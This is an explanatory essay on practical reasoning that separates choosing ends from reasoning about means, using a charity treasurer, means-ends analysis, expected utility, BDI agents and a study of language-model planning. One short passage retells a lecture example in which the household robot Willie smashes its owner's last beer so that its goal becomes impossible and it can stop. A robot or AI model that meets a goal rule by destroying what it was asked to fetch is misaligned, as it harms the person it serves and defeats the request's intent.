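# Choosing Ends and Reasoning About Means: How Each Works and How Each Should Be Judged

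## The difference between choosing an end and reasoning about means

Practical reasoning is how people work out what to do. It involves choosing what to aim at and finding the steps towards it, which philosophers call the end and the means. A person can do one well and the other badly, and the remedies differ. Better information and clearer thinking will fix a poor plan, but they may make someone with a bad aim more dangerous.

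Philosophers have long disputed how much of a role reason has in choosing ends. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends", a claim Schmidtz (2008) quotes in *Choosing Ends* in order to disagree with it. The view goes back to David Hume, who denied that an end can be unreasonable in itself. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) lists among the subject's main open questions whether the norms of practical reason allow criticism of ends or only of means. Answering that question requires first distinguishing the choice of an end from reasoning about means, and a single example can show most of the difference.

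The treasurer of a charity controls its reserve fund. She may want to spend it on a clinic for a district that has no doctor, or to take it for herself. She may plan well or badly in either case.

| | Means right | Means wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End right | She checks the licensing rules, leases a suitable building and hires a nurse. The clinic opens. | She signs a long lease on a building where the city allows no medical use. The rent uses up the fund and the clinic never opens. |
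| End wrong | She bills the charity through a company that she secretly owns. Nobody notices, and she keeps the money. | She writes herself cheques on the one account that the auditor reads every month. The charity gets its money back. |

The division is Aristotle's. All well-being, according to Aristotle, in *Politics*, depends on choosing a right end and on discovering the actions that lead to it, and the two may come apart. Some people have the right end before them and fail to attain it. Others succeed in all the means to a bad end, and others again fail in both. A shorter passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* (in Rackham's translation, 1981) lists the same three failures and adds that goodness of character makes the aim right, while a different faculty hits on the steps. (Aristotle's word for bare skill at reaching any end, good or bad, is cleverness.)

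Aristotle's example in the *Politics* is medicine, where physicians may use a treatment that does not work and may also misunderstand what health is. A physician who makes the second mistake wants the patient to be healthy but has the wrong idea of health, whereas the embezzling treasurer knows exactly what she is after. "End wrong" therefore covers both misunderstanding a good aim and pursuing a bad aim that one understands clearly.

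"Means right" measures only whether the steps lead to the end. A treasurer who forges a donor's signature to pay for the clinic belongs in the top left cell if the forgery works. Forging the signature is plainly wrong, but neither the rows nor the columns record that. The number of failures also doesn't track the harm. An embezzler who has a bad end and botches the means harms the charity less than one who has the same end and gets the means right.

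### Ends, means and final ends

Here, the word "end" covers both actions, such as opening a clinic, and states of affairs, such as the district having one. Schmidtz uses the word descriptively, for things people do pursue rather than things they ought to pursue. In this sense, the embezzler's end is as much an end as the clinic is, and calling it a bad one requires a further argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" to refer to actions, choices and intentions, not the tools or money they make use of. Means can serve an end in several ways. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Registering for a conference meets a precondition of attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, not a cause of it. Means that help make up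 the end in this way are called constitutive means. In all these cases, a means only needs some chance of helping to achieve its end.

Schmidtz distinguishes kinds of ends with the example of a man who wakes up wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run just for the sake of being out running, the run is a final end. If he runs in order to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. If he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive means to that (Schmidtz calls it a "constitutive end"), since running two miles is getting exercise. These distinctions matter because each kind invites a different criticism. We can ask whether an instrumental end helps bring about the further end, and whether a constitutive means amounts to the thing wanted. Suppose the treasurer's clinic hands out only vitamins. Her critics can deny that this counts as providing a district with medical care without disputing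 what the vitamins will cause.

A person can want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The treasurer may want the clinic for its own sake, because it will reduce infant deaths, and because it will build her reputation. We can't tell from her choice alone which of these reasons she has. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an everyday example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she likes ice cream and chose vegetables for her health.

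Whether something is an end or a means thus depends on where in a chain of aims one starts, and so does the treasurer's place in the table. Embezzlement is usually a means to something else. A treasurer who steals to pay for her son's operation has a bad end if one starts from the theft, but a good end and objectionable means if one starts from the operation. To keep the case fixed, we will assume that the treasurer in the table wants the charity's money for herself and has no further aim that would excuse wanting it.

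Such chains also show why justifying final ends is a special problem. If asked why she is leasing a building, the treasurer can point to the clinic, and if asked why she wants a clinic, she can point to the infants. Each answer justifies one aim by a further aim, but a final end has no further aim to justify it. Schmidtz concludes that its justification must be of a different kind, which a model concerned only with means to given ends cannot supply. Defenders of that model accept that every chain of justification stops at something unjustified. Schmidtz rejects this and thinks people can choose even final ends rationally.

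Aristotle compares the end to an assumption in geometry. A doctor takes for granted that his patient ought to be healthy and considers only whether the patient ought to take walks. This seems right as a description of a doctor at work, but it leaves open whether the same person, deciding at eighteen what to do with his life, could have reasoned about becoming a doctor.

Max Weber's distinction between instrumentally rational and value-rational action is similar but not identical to the one between reasoning about means and choosing ends. In Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), action is *zweckrational*, or instrumentally rational, when the actor uses expectations about things and other people as "conditions" or "means" to "the actor's own rationally chosen ends". It is *wertrational*, or value-rational, when it rests on a conscious belief in the absolute value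 of some form of behaviour, "entirely for its own sake" and whatever its prospects of success. Later writers, including Wallace and Kiesewetter, use *Zweckrationalität* for the choice of means to ends that the agent simply has, but Weber's instrumentally rational actor also weighs possible ends against one another.

### Where a plan can go wrong

"Means wrong" covers failures that have little in common. Suppose the treasurer wants the clinic and does not get it. She may have falsely believed that the city allows medical use of the building, which is a fault in her beliefs about the world. Or she may have known that the clinic needed a licence and that she had to apply by Friday, and still intended to open it, but never formed the intention to apply. That fault lies in the step from end and belief to intention. Or she may have done everything right until the last moment and then typed the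 wrong account number into the transfer, which is a fault in execution. Counting the end itself, a fault can therefore lie in four places.

Aristotle has a rougher version of this. He writes that people err either in reasoning or in perception while doing the thing. Doctors can err in both ways, which is why they deliberate. In grammar, people err only in perception and action, and looking into those errors "would be an endless undertaking".

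False belief is the fault people most easily mistake for bad reasoning, and the standard case for distinguishing the two comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He thinks it is natural to say that the man has no reason to, although he thinks he has. But if the man does drink it, his desire and belief explain the act just as they would if the bottle held gin, and Williams grants that he is acting rationally relative to his false belief. The man is right about what he wants, reasons correctly about how to get it, and carries out the act properly, so his only fault is his belief about what the bottle contains.

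The man's mistake can also give him a new desire. Because he wants gin and believes this bottle contains it, he wants to drink what is in the bottle. Williams points out that a desire that depends on a false belief gives him no reason either. An onlooker who saw only that desire might conclude that the man likes petrol. Similarly, a treasurer determined to have one unsuitable building may seem to have a strange aim, when she has an ordinary aim and a false belief about the planning rules.

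The drinker may still be at fault for his belief, depending on his evidence, which Williams didn't specify. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, distinguish two versions of the case. In the first, the liquid looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman has just served it to the drinker, who ordered one. In the second, it looks and smells like petrol and is sitting in a mechanic's garage, and the drinker believes against all this evidence that it is gin and tonic.

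They then ask what the agent has reason to do, and distinguish three readings of the question. Relative to the facts, there is strong reason not to drink in either place. Relative to the agent's beliefs, there is strong reason to drink in both. The cases differ only relative to the evidence, which gives the agent reason to drink in the bar and reason to refrain in the garage. Fogal and Worsnip hold that the evidence is what matters when people call someone unreasonable, and that seems correct for the treasurer. She was unlucky if the city's register wrongly listed her building as approved for medical use, but at fault if she ignored a notice on the door forbidding it. The clinic fails to open in both cases, so the outcome doesn't show whether she was at fault.

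### Two questions in "is it rational?"

The drinker in the bar reasons well but, given the facts, has no reason to drink. The word "rational" is awkward here because it could describe either his thinking or his action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality separates two questions. The first is whether an agent's attitudes (such as beliefs, desires and intentions) and actions fit together. The second is what the agent has reason to do, or ought to do, where a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Many recent writers call the fitting together structural rationality and the response to reasons substantive rationality. This report uses the shorter terms "coherence" and "reasons".

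The requirement of coherence that matters most for means is instrumental coherence. An agent violates it by intending an end while refusing to intend what she believes is necessary for it. Suppose the embezzler intends to take the fund and believes she can do so only if she sets out to forge a second signature, but she will not set out to forge one. We can see that this combination is incoherent without deciding whether theft is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) argues that people who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing should still be able to agree that someone is incoherent if she intends it but does not intend the means she believes necessary. A trustee and an accomplice could both tell the embezzler that she is incoherent, but the trustee would advise her to resolve this by giving up the theft and the accomplice by forging the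 signature.

Stephen Darwall argued in 1983 against the view that someone like the muddled embezzler is ignoring a reason to forge. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational. But if that irrationality consisted in ignoring a reason, Jo would have a strong reason to use the cleaver, and would have created it merely by deciding to commit murder. Philosophers call this result bootstrapping, and Wallace and Kiesewetter report that it is widely thought implausible. Darwall avoided it by treating incoherence as a separate kind of failing, which implies nothing about what anyone has reason to do.

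The two failings are easiest to tell apart when one person has both. Fogal and Worsnip describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting them brings her no great pleasure, serves no other purpose and takes time she could use better, so she lacks sufficient reason to do it. She also knows that she must keep track of the number so far, but she can't be bothered to. This is a second fault, and it can't be that she is neglecting a good reason to keep track, because she has none when the count is pointless. Talia belongs in the bottom right cell of the table with the treasurer who writes cheques the auditor will see, though she fails to intend a step she knows is necessary, while the treasurer may simply not know what auditors read.

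The competent embezzler is a harder case because she passes the test of coherence. She intends to have the money, has true beliefs about how to get it, and intends and carries out each step. Whether she has reason to take the money depends on what reasons are. On a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons depend on what she ultimately desires. If the embezzler wants the money most, she has reason to take it, and on the versions of the theory set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she ought to. On a value-based theory, her reasons depend on what is worth pursuing, whatever she desires, and presumably she ought not to take it. The entry illustrates the point with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it, so that pressing the button coheres perfectly with everything else in his mind.

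Desire-based theories don't support the treasurer's scheme as readily as this suggests. The versions in question judge an action by the agent's strongest intrinsic desires taken as a whole, meaning her desires for things for their own sake. The same entry describes a man who cares most about his health but lights a cigarette from habit. His intention to light up is locally coherent because it fits his intention to smoke, but it doesn't fit what he wants overall. If the treasurer cares more about her colleagues' trust than about the money, and her scheme will lose her that trust, she is in the same position as the smoker, and even a desire-based theorist can tell her to stop. Desire-based theories and their rivals disagree only about an embezzler whose desires all favor embezzling.

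Ralph Wedgwood holds that there is no real difference between being coherent and responding to reasons, because someone who goes against her evidence already has conflicting mental states. Fogal and Worsnip reply that this stretches the word "incoherent" too far. Their reply is persuasive for ordinary misjudgements, because a person who honestly overrates a piece of evidence has made a mistake, but her beliefs need not conflict. John Broome accepts that there are facts about what people ought to do but wants to use "rational" only for coherence, so in his usage the competent embezzler may be perfectly rational. A value-based theorist who uses "rational" for responding to reasons would call her irrational, at least if she is in a position to see why she should leave the money where it is. Broome and this theorist could still agree that her attitudes are coherent and that she ought to leave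 the fund alone.

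## How an agent finds means to an end

### Working back from the end

In Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a person looking for means starts with the end and works backwards, asking what would bring it about. If several things would, he looks for the easiest and best of them. If only one would, he asks how to bring that about, then how to bring about whatever that requires, and so on until he reaches something he can do himself. He then acts in the opposite order, starting with the step he discovered last.

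Suppose the treasurer wants her clinic open. It needs a licence, the city licenses only buildings it has inspected, and it inspects a building when someone files a request. The request form is in her desk. She reasons backward from opening the clinic to filling in the form, then carries out the steps in the reverse order, starting with the form.

Aristotle compares the search for means to the way geometers analyse a construction. They suppose the figure already exists, ask what they would need to draw to get it, and work backward until they reach a line they know how to draw.

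The search can also fail. Aristotle says that someone who needs money for a project and can't get it gives up, though he counts as possible what the person's friends could do for him. We settle some questions by perception rather than deliberation, such as whether this is bread and whether it is properly baked, and a person who deliberated about everything would never finish.

Aristotle doesn't say how much to give up when a step proves impossible. If the landlord refuses to lease, the treasurer should give up that building, but she should give up the clinic only if every other means fails too. He also doesn't say which obstacle to tackle first when there are several.

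### Means-ends analysis

*A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) describes an early computer program, the General Problem Solver, that offers one answer to the question of order. Newell, Shaw and Simon modelled the program on college students thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. Their everyday example is a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance. A car changes distance, but his needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop.

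Newell and colleagues call this means-ends analysis. It relies on "operators", which are actions that turn one state into another, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Compare the present state with the desired one. If they match, stop.
2. Pick the most difficult difference between them.
3. Find an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the present state doesn't allow that operator, make it a new goal to reach a state that does, and go to step 1 with that goal.
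5. Apply the operator and return to step 1.

The treasurer has money but no licence, building or nurse. She thinks the licence will be the hardest to get, so she begins there.

| Goal | Hardest difference | Operator | What the operator requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the clinic | No licence | Apply to the city | A building |
| Have a building | No lease | Sign a lease | The board's consent |
| Have the board's consent | No vote | Call a vote | Nothing she lacks |

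She calls the vote, signs the lease and obtains the licence. She then compares her situation with her goal again, finds that she still has no nurse, and hires one. Starting with the hardest difference makes sense because the easy ones can usually wait, but it depends on her ranking them correctly. If nurses are scarcer than licences in her district, she may be paying rent on a clinic she cannot staff.

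The program also needs a way to abandon a bad line of search. In one of the paper's examples, it starts from the formula "R, and if not-P then Q" and has to derive "Q or P, and R". It first swaps the two halves. It then finds an "if-then" where it needs an "or", and tries a rule that would help only after it had removed another difference. It rejects removing that difference as a subgoal because doing so is no easier than the original problem, and tries a second rule, which works. The derivation takes sixteen goals and subgoals.

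Newell and colleagues present the method as a heuristic that often works but is not guaranteed to. They note that none of the chess or checkers programs of the time made essential use of breaking a goal into easier ones. The programmers also supplied much of the necessary knowledge, telling the program which operators affect which differences and how to rank the differences by difficulty. The search can only combine the agent's existing beliefs about what leads to what.

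### Choosing between uncertain means

Often several routes lead towards an end and none is certain to reach it. The standard rule for comparing them is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each possible outcome o of an action a, the agent multiplies the probability of that outcome, given the action, by its utility, which measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own lights. The sum is the action's expected utility. (Assigning such utilities to an agent presupposes that her preferences meet certain consistency axioms.)

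Suppose the treasurer has time either to apply for a grant or to hold a gala. The grant application has a 0.5 chance of bringing in 100,000 dollars, the gala has a 0.9 chance of bringing in 60,000, and failure brings in nothing. If every dollar counts equally, the gala wins:

- Grant: 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000
- Gala: 0.9 × 60,000 = 54,000

Now suppose her end is a clinic that costs 100,000 dollars, the charity has no other money, and a smaller sum is useless to her. If we give the clinic a utility of 1 and anything less a utility of 0, the grant scores 0.5 and the gala scores 0, because even a successful gala leaves her 40,000 dollars short. Her choice reverses because her end has changed, although her beliefs about the grant and the gala are the same.

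If the charity already has 40,000 dollars, the gala becomes the better option again, because a successful gala would then pay for the clinic and has a 0.9 chance of success, compared with 0.5 for the grant. "Raise money" is therefore too vague an end to settle which option she should choose. She needs to know what the money is for and how much she already has.

The formula requires a lot of information. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, imagines having to choose between fighting for a cause he deeply believes in and staying with a family that needs him. His friends tell him to list the outcomes, assign probabilities and utilities, and multiply. He could make up the numbers, but he sees no reason to trust the formula when he has "nothing but question marks to plug into it". This is a good objection to using the formula to make such decisions, but the formula may still correctly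 describe what a fully informed person would choose.

### How plans narrow the search

The formula also can't be applied until somebody has thought of the options, such as the grant and the gala. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that a list of options is already the result of means-end reasoning. Research on AI planning concentrated on finding a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, rather than on weighing options. A rational agent has to do both, and both take time, during which the world may change.

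Their solution draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, in which adopting a plan both leads an agent to act and shapes her later reasoning. Suppose the treasurer decides on Monday to apply for the grant, which is due on Friday. She now has to work out the means, such as who will prepare the budget. Her decision also rules out options that conflict with it. If someone invites her to a dinner on Thursday, when she will need to be writing, she can decline without weighing the pleasures of the dinner against the value of the grant. She can also stop asking whether the gala would have been better.

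Plans can do this even when they are incomplete. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, an agent decides to buy a book but leaves open how she will pay. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch doesn't conflict with this, because she could use a credit card. The plans conflict once she decides to pay for the book in cash. Settling details early therefore rules out more options than necessary, but if she settles them too late, she will violate instrumental coherence by intending the end without intending the means.

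A screen that removed every option in conflict with the agent's plan would be dangerous. Suppose a donor offers the treasurer a furnished clinic if she will fly out to meet him on the day the application is due. The screen would normally remove this option because the trip conflicts with her plan. Bratman and colleagues add a "filter override", which lets through some incompatible options that seem important enough to consider. The override only makes her consider the offer, and she may still decide to stay with the grant.

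They leave open what should trigger the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, observes that the trigger has to take much less effort than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. For the same reason, it can't perfectly predict what deliberation would conclude. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible prospect is valuable enough on some dimension that she can assess with almost no effort. The treasurer can see at a glance that a furnished clinic is worth more than the grant. An agent following this proposal would miss an offer whose value showed only on close reading, but any test that takes so little effort will miss some good options.

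### Separating goals from plans in a program

Bratman's theory became the basis of a family of programs known as belief-desire-intention, or BDI, agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why such a program needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires, using an air traffic system that they were testing at Sydney airport. The system has beliefs about things like the wind, and desires such as landing particular aircraft at particular times. The wind may change while the system is still calculating, or after it has settled on a sequence of landings. A system that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, which it may not have time to do. A conventional program would finish the sequence it had chosen, whatever changed. To reconsider after some changes but not others, the system has to store the course of action it has chosen, and this stored choice is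 its intention.

Michael Wooldridge's lecture slides *Practical Reasoning Agents* build up the control loop of such an agent in stages. In a slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

```
repeat:
    observe the world and update beliefs
    list the options, given beliefs and current intentions
    choose among them                    (deliberation: which goal)
    make a plan for the chosen goal      (planning: how)
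    while steps remain and the goal is neither achieved nor impossible:
        carry out the next step
        observe the world and update beliefs
        if it is time to reconsider, choose among the options again
        if the plan no longer works, make a new plan
```

The loop separates commitment to an end from commitment to a means. If the treasurer's landlord withdraws, she follows the last line and looks for another building, still intending to open a clinic. Only the line above it could lead her to give up the clinic for something else.

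"Deliberation" here means choosing goals, whereas Aristotle uses the word for working out means and denies that anyone deliberates about ends. In Bratman and colleagues' design, deliberation is the process that chooses between options proposed by the means-end reasoner, such as the library and the bookshop as ways to get a book. So the same decision can count as planning in one account and as deliberation in another.

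The separation is also less complete than it appears in the loop. The slides describe an architecture called PRS in which each agent has a library of ready-made plans, and "an agent with no plans has no options". The goals such an agent can adopt depend on what it already knows how to do. Similarly, people rarely set out to achieve things they have no idea how to begin.

Deciding when an agent may drop a goal is harder than it looks. A "single-minded" agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. The slides include a story about Willie, a household robot that follows this rule. When its owner asks for his last beer, Willie fetches the bottle, smashes it and leaves. The rule lets Willie drop the goal because smashing the bottle has made success impossible.

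### How often to reconsider

Reconsidering takes time that the agent could spend acting, but an agent that never reconsiders will keep pursuing goals it can no longer achieve. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off with a simulated agent in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes. Holes appear and disappear while the agent is planning and moving. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how often the agent reconsidered. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, and "cautious" agents reconsidered after every action.

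Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time revisiting decisions that didn't need it. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole they were heading for was no longer worth pursuing and could switch to a new one nearby. How often an agent should reconsider therefore depends on the environment as well as on the agent.

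An agent can also take a middle course between these extremes. Kinny and Georgeff tried bold agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the target hole, and these did better than agents that ignored such events. Rao and Georgeff conclude more generally that an agent can limit how often it reconsiders if it can detect significant changes instantly. This is easy on a small grid, but the treasurer has no comparable way of knowing whether the foundation reading her application has lost interest in clinics.

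### Where the search breaks down

Some plans fail because they include a step that the agent can't take. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in plans made by language models. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of which had no solution. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck and plane, and moving hospital patients between beds. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the language models, that determined whether each action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

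In the offline version, a model had to write out a complete plan. In the online version, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation at any point, but an impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best result in both versions, completing 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) offline, with a prompt to think step by step, and 16 of 40 online. Most failures in both versions came from actions whose preconditions did not hold.

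The drop is surprising, because an online agent could have written a complete plan before acting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed themselves too confidently, and compare them to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. The resemblance is only partial, because nothing in these tasks changed unless the agent changed it, so a bold agent with a sound plan would have lost nothing by refusing to reconsider. The language models, however, often started to act before they had a complete plan. They also inspected the situation before only 7.3% of their actions, but the lack of inspection can't be the whole explanation, since the offline planners did better without inspecting anything.

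The models also rarely recognised that a task had no solution. They did so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and in the rest they usually produced a plan that could not work, whereas Aristotle's deliberator gives up on reaching an impossibility. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. The tests covered only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all old by late 2026 and none trained for long reasoning. The results show how planning can fail, but they are weak evidence of how well the best current models plan.

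A possible step can also get in the way of the end. In the slides' blocks world, a robot arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose three blocks are on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting A on B first achieves half of the goal, but the arm then has to take A off again before it can move B. Planning programs can catch this because they list what each action makes false as well as what it makes true. The treasurer makes the same mistake if she leases a building so expensive that she can't pay a nurse. The lease removes one difference between what she has and what she wants, but it prevents her from removing another.

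Missed options are harder to detect. If the treasurer never thinks of a mobile clinic, she will not compare one with a lease, but her reasoning about the options she did consider may be faultless, and she may have no false beliefs or incoherent intentions. A screen that removes too many options, which Bratman and colleagues call a "clogged" filter, can have the same effect. Since nothing in her own thinking will alert her to the gap, the best remedy may be to consult others. Aristotle remarks that we do this on important questions because we don't trust ourselves to decide alone.

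Looking for more options has a cost too, and an agent can search for too long. Schmidtz compares two rules for stopping. An optimiser who takes the cost of searching into account stops when

P × U − C < 0

where P is the probability that further search will turn up something better, U is the gain from finding it, and C is the cost of searching. Suppose another week of looking would give the treasurer a 0.1 chance of finding a building that saves 5,000 dollars, and would cost 800 dollars in staff time. The expected gain is 500 dollars, so she should stop. A satisficer uses a different rule and stops at the first option that is good enough. The treasurer might decide in advance to take the first building that the city will license, that patients can reach by bus, and that rents for less than 3,000 dollars a month.

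The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver. Schmidtz argues that satisficing differs from optimising, even when the optimiser takes the time and effort of searching into account, because the two rules need different information even if they stop at the same place. A satisficer needs only a standard and a way to tell whether an option meets it, while an optimiser has to estimate the chance of finding something better, which the treasurer may have no way of knowing.

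Schmidtz doesn't think satisficing is always rational. If someone already has all the options in front of her and knows how they rank, it is hard to see why she should take anything but the best. Satisficing makes more sense when she has to look for options one by one, knows exactly what she wants, and has other uses for her time. A friend of Schmidtz's listed the features he wanted in a house, resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them, and bought the first house he saw, which had 85%.

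The weak point of satisficing is the standard for what counts as good enough. Schmidtz admits that he knows no precise way to set it, and someone who sets it too low will stop at a poor option. He does allow the standard to change during the search. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that she was too pessimistic and keep looking. A satisficer can also have ambitious aims, because satisficing concerns how she searches rather than how much she wants. Someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty could still take the first route that will get her there.

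## What it takes to be rational about means

Someone who has found the means to her end can still fail to take them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of John Broome's about a man in a burning hotel who intends to live. He knows that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window, but he stays on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. His fault is that he doesn't move from his end and his belief about the means to an intention to go through the window. He has no false beliefs about the fire or the window, and there is nothing wrong with intending to live.

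The example is awkward for Hume, who thought that an intention could be called unreasonable only when it rested on a false belief, and that even then, strictly, the belief was unreasonable, not the intention. Rage, depression and grief can also stop people from intending what they know is necessary, without changing what they believe. A follower of Hume would have to say either that such cases never happen or that nobody in them is irrational.

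### What the norm forbids

The norm that the man in the hotel violates is instrumental coherence. More exactly:

*It is a fault to intend to E, believe that one will E only if one intends now to M, and not intend to M.*

Here E is the end and M is the means. Philosophers largely agree that anyone in this position violates some requirement, though they disagree about which one. Each part of the wording excludes cases that would otherwise be wrongly counted as faults.

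The norm applies only to means that the agent believes necessary. If the treasurer thinks that either of two buildings would suit her clinic, she can follow the norm without intending to lease the first. Some philosophers find this restriction too narrow, because people can also be irrational about means that aren't necessary. If the treasurer finds five suitable buildings and never sets about leasing any of them, she violates the norm only once she believes that she must now choose one.

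The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary, not merely that the means will occur. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she will pull the tooth whether she intends the pain or not. But she won't pull it unless she intends to use her instruments, so she would be incoherent if she didn't intend to use them.

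The word "now" in the norm allows for delay. A new doctoral student knows that she will one day have to submit some final paperwork, but she can trust herself to form the intention to do so when the time comes. Joseph Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, describes a smoker who wants to quit and has failed with two gradual plans. He now believes that only stopping altogether will work, but he is still working up the resolve. Raz thinks he is not yet irrational. The smoker also complies with the norm, provided he believes he can still form the intention later. He would still comply if he sincerely believed this every day for thirty years, which suggests that the norm doesn't cover everything that can go wrong between having an end and taking the means to it.

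Whether an agent is rational about means depends on which means she believes are necessary, even if she is wrong. Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are "indispensably necessary" to it, so far as reason guides him. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, corrects this to the means that the agent believes are necessary. The treasurer isn't incoherent for failing to seek a permit she has never heard of, but she would be if she wrongly thought she needed the permit and still didn't intend to seek it.

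The norm applies to intentions, not to mere desires. Jonathan Way, in an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film that is showing for the last time. She can't do both, so she will fail to take the means to something she wants. That isn't irrational, but intending to do both would be.

Uncertain beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose I believe, without being certain, that I will arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car. I won't steal it, but I think there is a tiny chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think I may still rationally intend to arrive on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that I can rationally have the goal of arriving on time without intending to. This keeps the norm intact and fits how people talk, since someone pedalling off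 with almost no hope would say "I'll try" and not "I'll be there at nine".

### The ruler and the rival

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, but he doesn't intend to kill him. The norm implies that he is at fault, but it can't be right that, given his end and his belief, he ought to intend the killing. Although that is the obvious way to describe his fault, it is the bootstrapping that Darwall wanted to avoid.

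Many philosophers think that the trouble lies in where the requirement is placed in the sentence. Write R(…) for "rationality requires that …" and an arrow for "if … then". The norm then has two readings:

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| In words | If you intend to E and believe that you will E only if you intend to M, then rationality requires that you intend to M. | Rationality requires that, if you intend to E and believe that you will E only if you intend to M, you intend to M. |
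| In symbols | (intend E and believe M necessary) → R(intend M) | R((intend E and believe M necessary) → intend M) |
| How the ruler can comply | Intend the killing | Intend the killing, give up the intention to stay in power, or give up the belief that staying in power requires the killing |

The ruler meets both conditions before the arrow in the narrow formula, so under that formula rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend it. The wide formula implies only that he must change something, which he could do by preparing to leave office.

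The wide formula leads to the bad result only with a further rule: if rationality requires that p → q, and p is true, then rationality requires q. Few people accept this rule, and an argument of Broome's shows why. Suppose rationality requires people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Every proposition entails itself, so rationality requires that if Ali believes he is Superman, he believes he is Superman. The further rule would then imply that if Ali does believe he is Superman, rationality requires him to believe it.

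Some philosophers keep the narrow formula and reinterpret "ought". Way reports Stephen Finlay's proposal that "the ruler ought to intend the killing" means roughly that he won't stay in power unless he intends it. Even the rival could accept that. But the sentence is then no criticism of the ruler, and it is hard to see why ignoring it would make him irrational.

The main objection to the wide formula itself is that it treats all three ways of complying alike. Suppose the treasurer intends to open her clinic, believes she must apply for a licence today, and doesn't intend to apply. She could comply by applying, by giving up the clinic, or by ceasing to believe that clinics need licences. The third looks like wishful thinking if she drops the belief merely because she doesn't feel like applying. Critics such as Kolodny and Mark Schroeder add that giving up an end seems more like escaping the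 requirement than obeying it.

Defenders of the wide formula reply that it only identifies which combinations of attitudes are incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality, they add separate rules about which attitudes a person may base on which others, and one of these forbids the treasurer to drop a belief because it is inconvenient. This seems a good reply, because she could give up the same belief without fault if she rang the city and learned that small clinics are exempt. The fault in the first case was her reason for giving it up. The wide formula also allows the ruler to give up his end by retiring, which is an advantage because he shows no sign of irrationality in doing so.

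### How reasons pass from ends to means

Being coherent is different from having a reason to take a step. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, proposes what he calls the facilitative principle to explain when we have such reasons. If you have a reason to do something, and no competing reason defeats it, then you have reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to you that would help you do it.

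On this principle, the reason for the means comes from whatever makes the end worth pursuing, whether or not the agent has adopted the end. Raz's example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career, so feeding the child is not among her ends. She still has a reason to feed him, and it would be absurd to say that she has no reason to buy food. Conversely, a would-be murderer gains no reason to buy poison by making it his goal to kill someone. Nor does the embezzling treasurer gain a reason to set up a sham company, unless she already had a reason to take the money.

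Such principles can't replace the norm of coherence, because the two apply to different people. Way considers someone who could go to the beach or the mountains, both worth visiting. If she settles on the beach and then won't take the steps needed to get there, she is irrational, although it was never true that she ought to go to the beach. He also mentions a man who pursues an affair with his neighbour's wife, knowing that he ought not to have this end. The man still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means to it.

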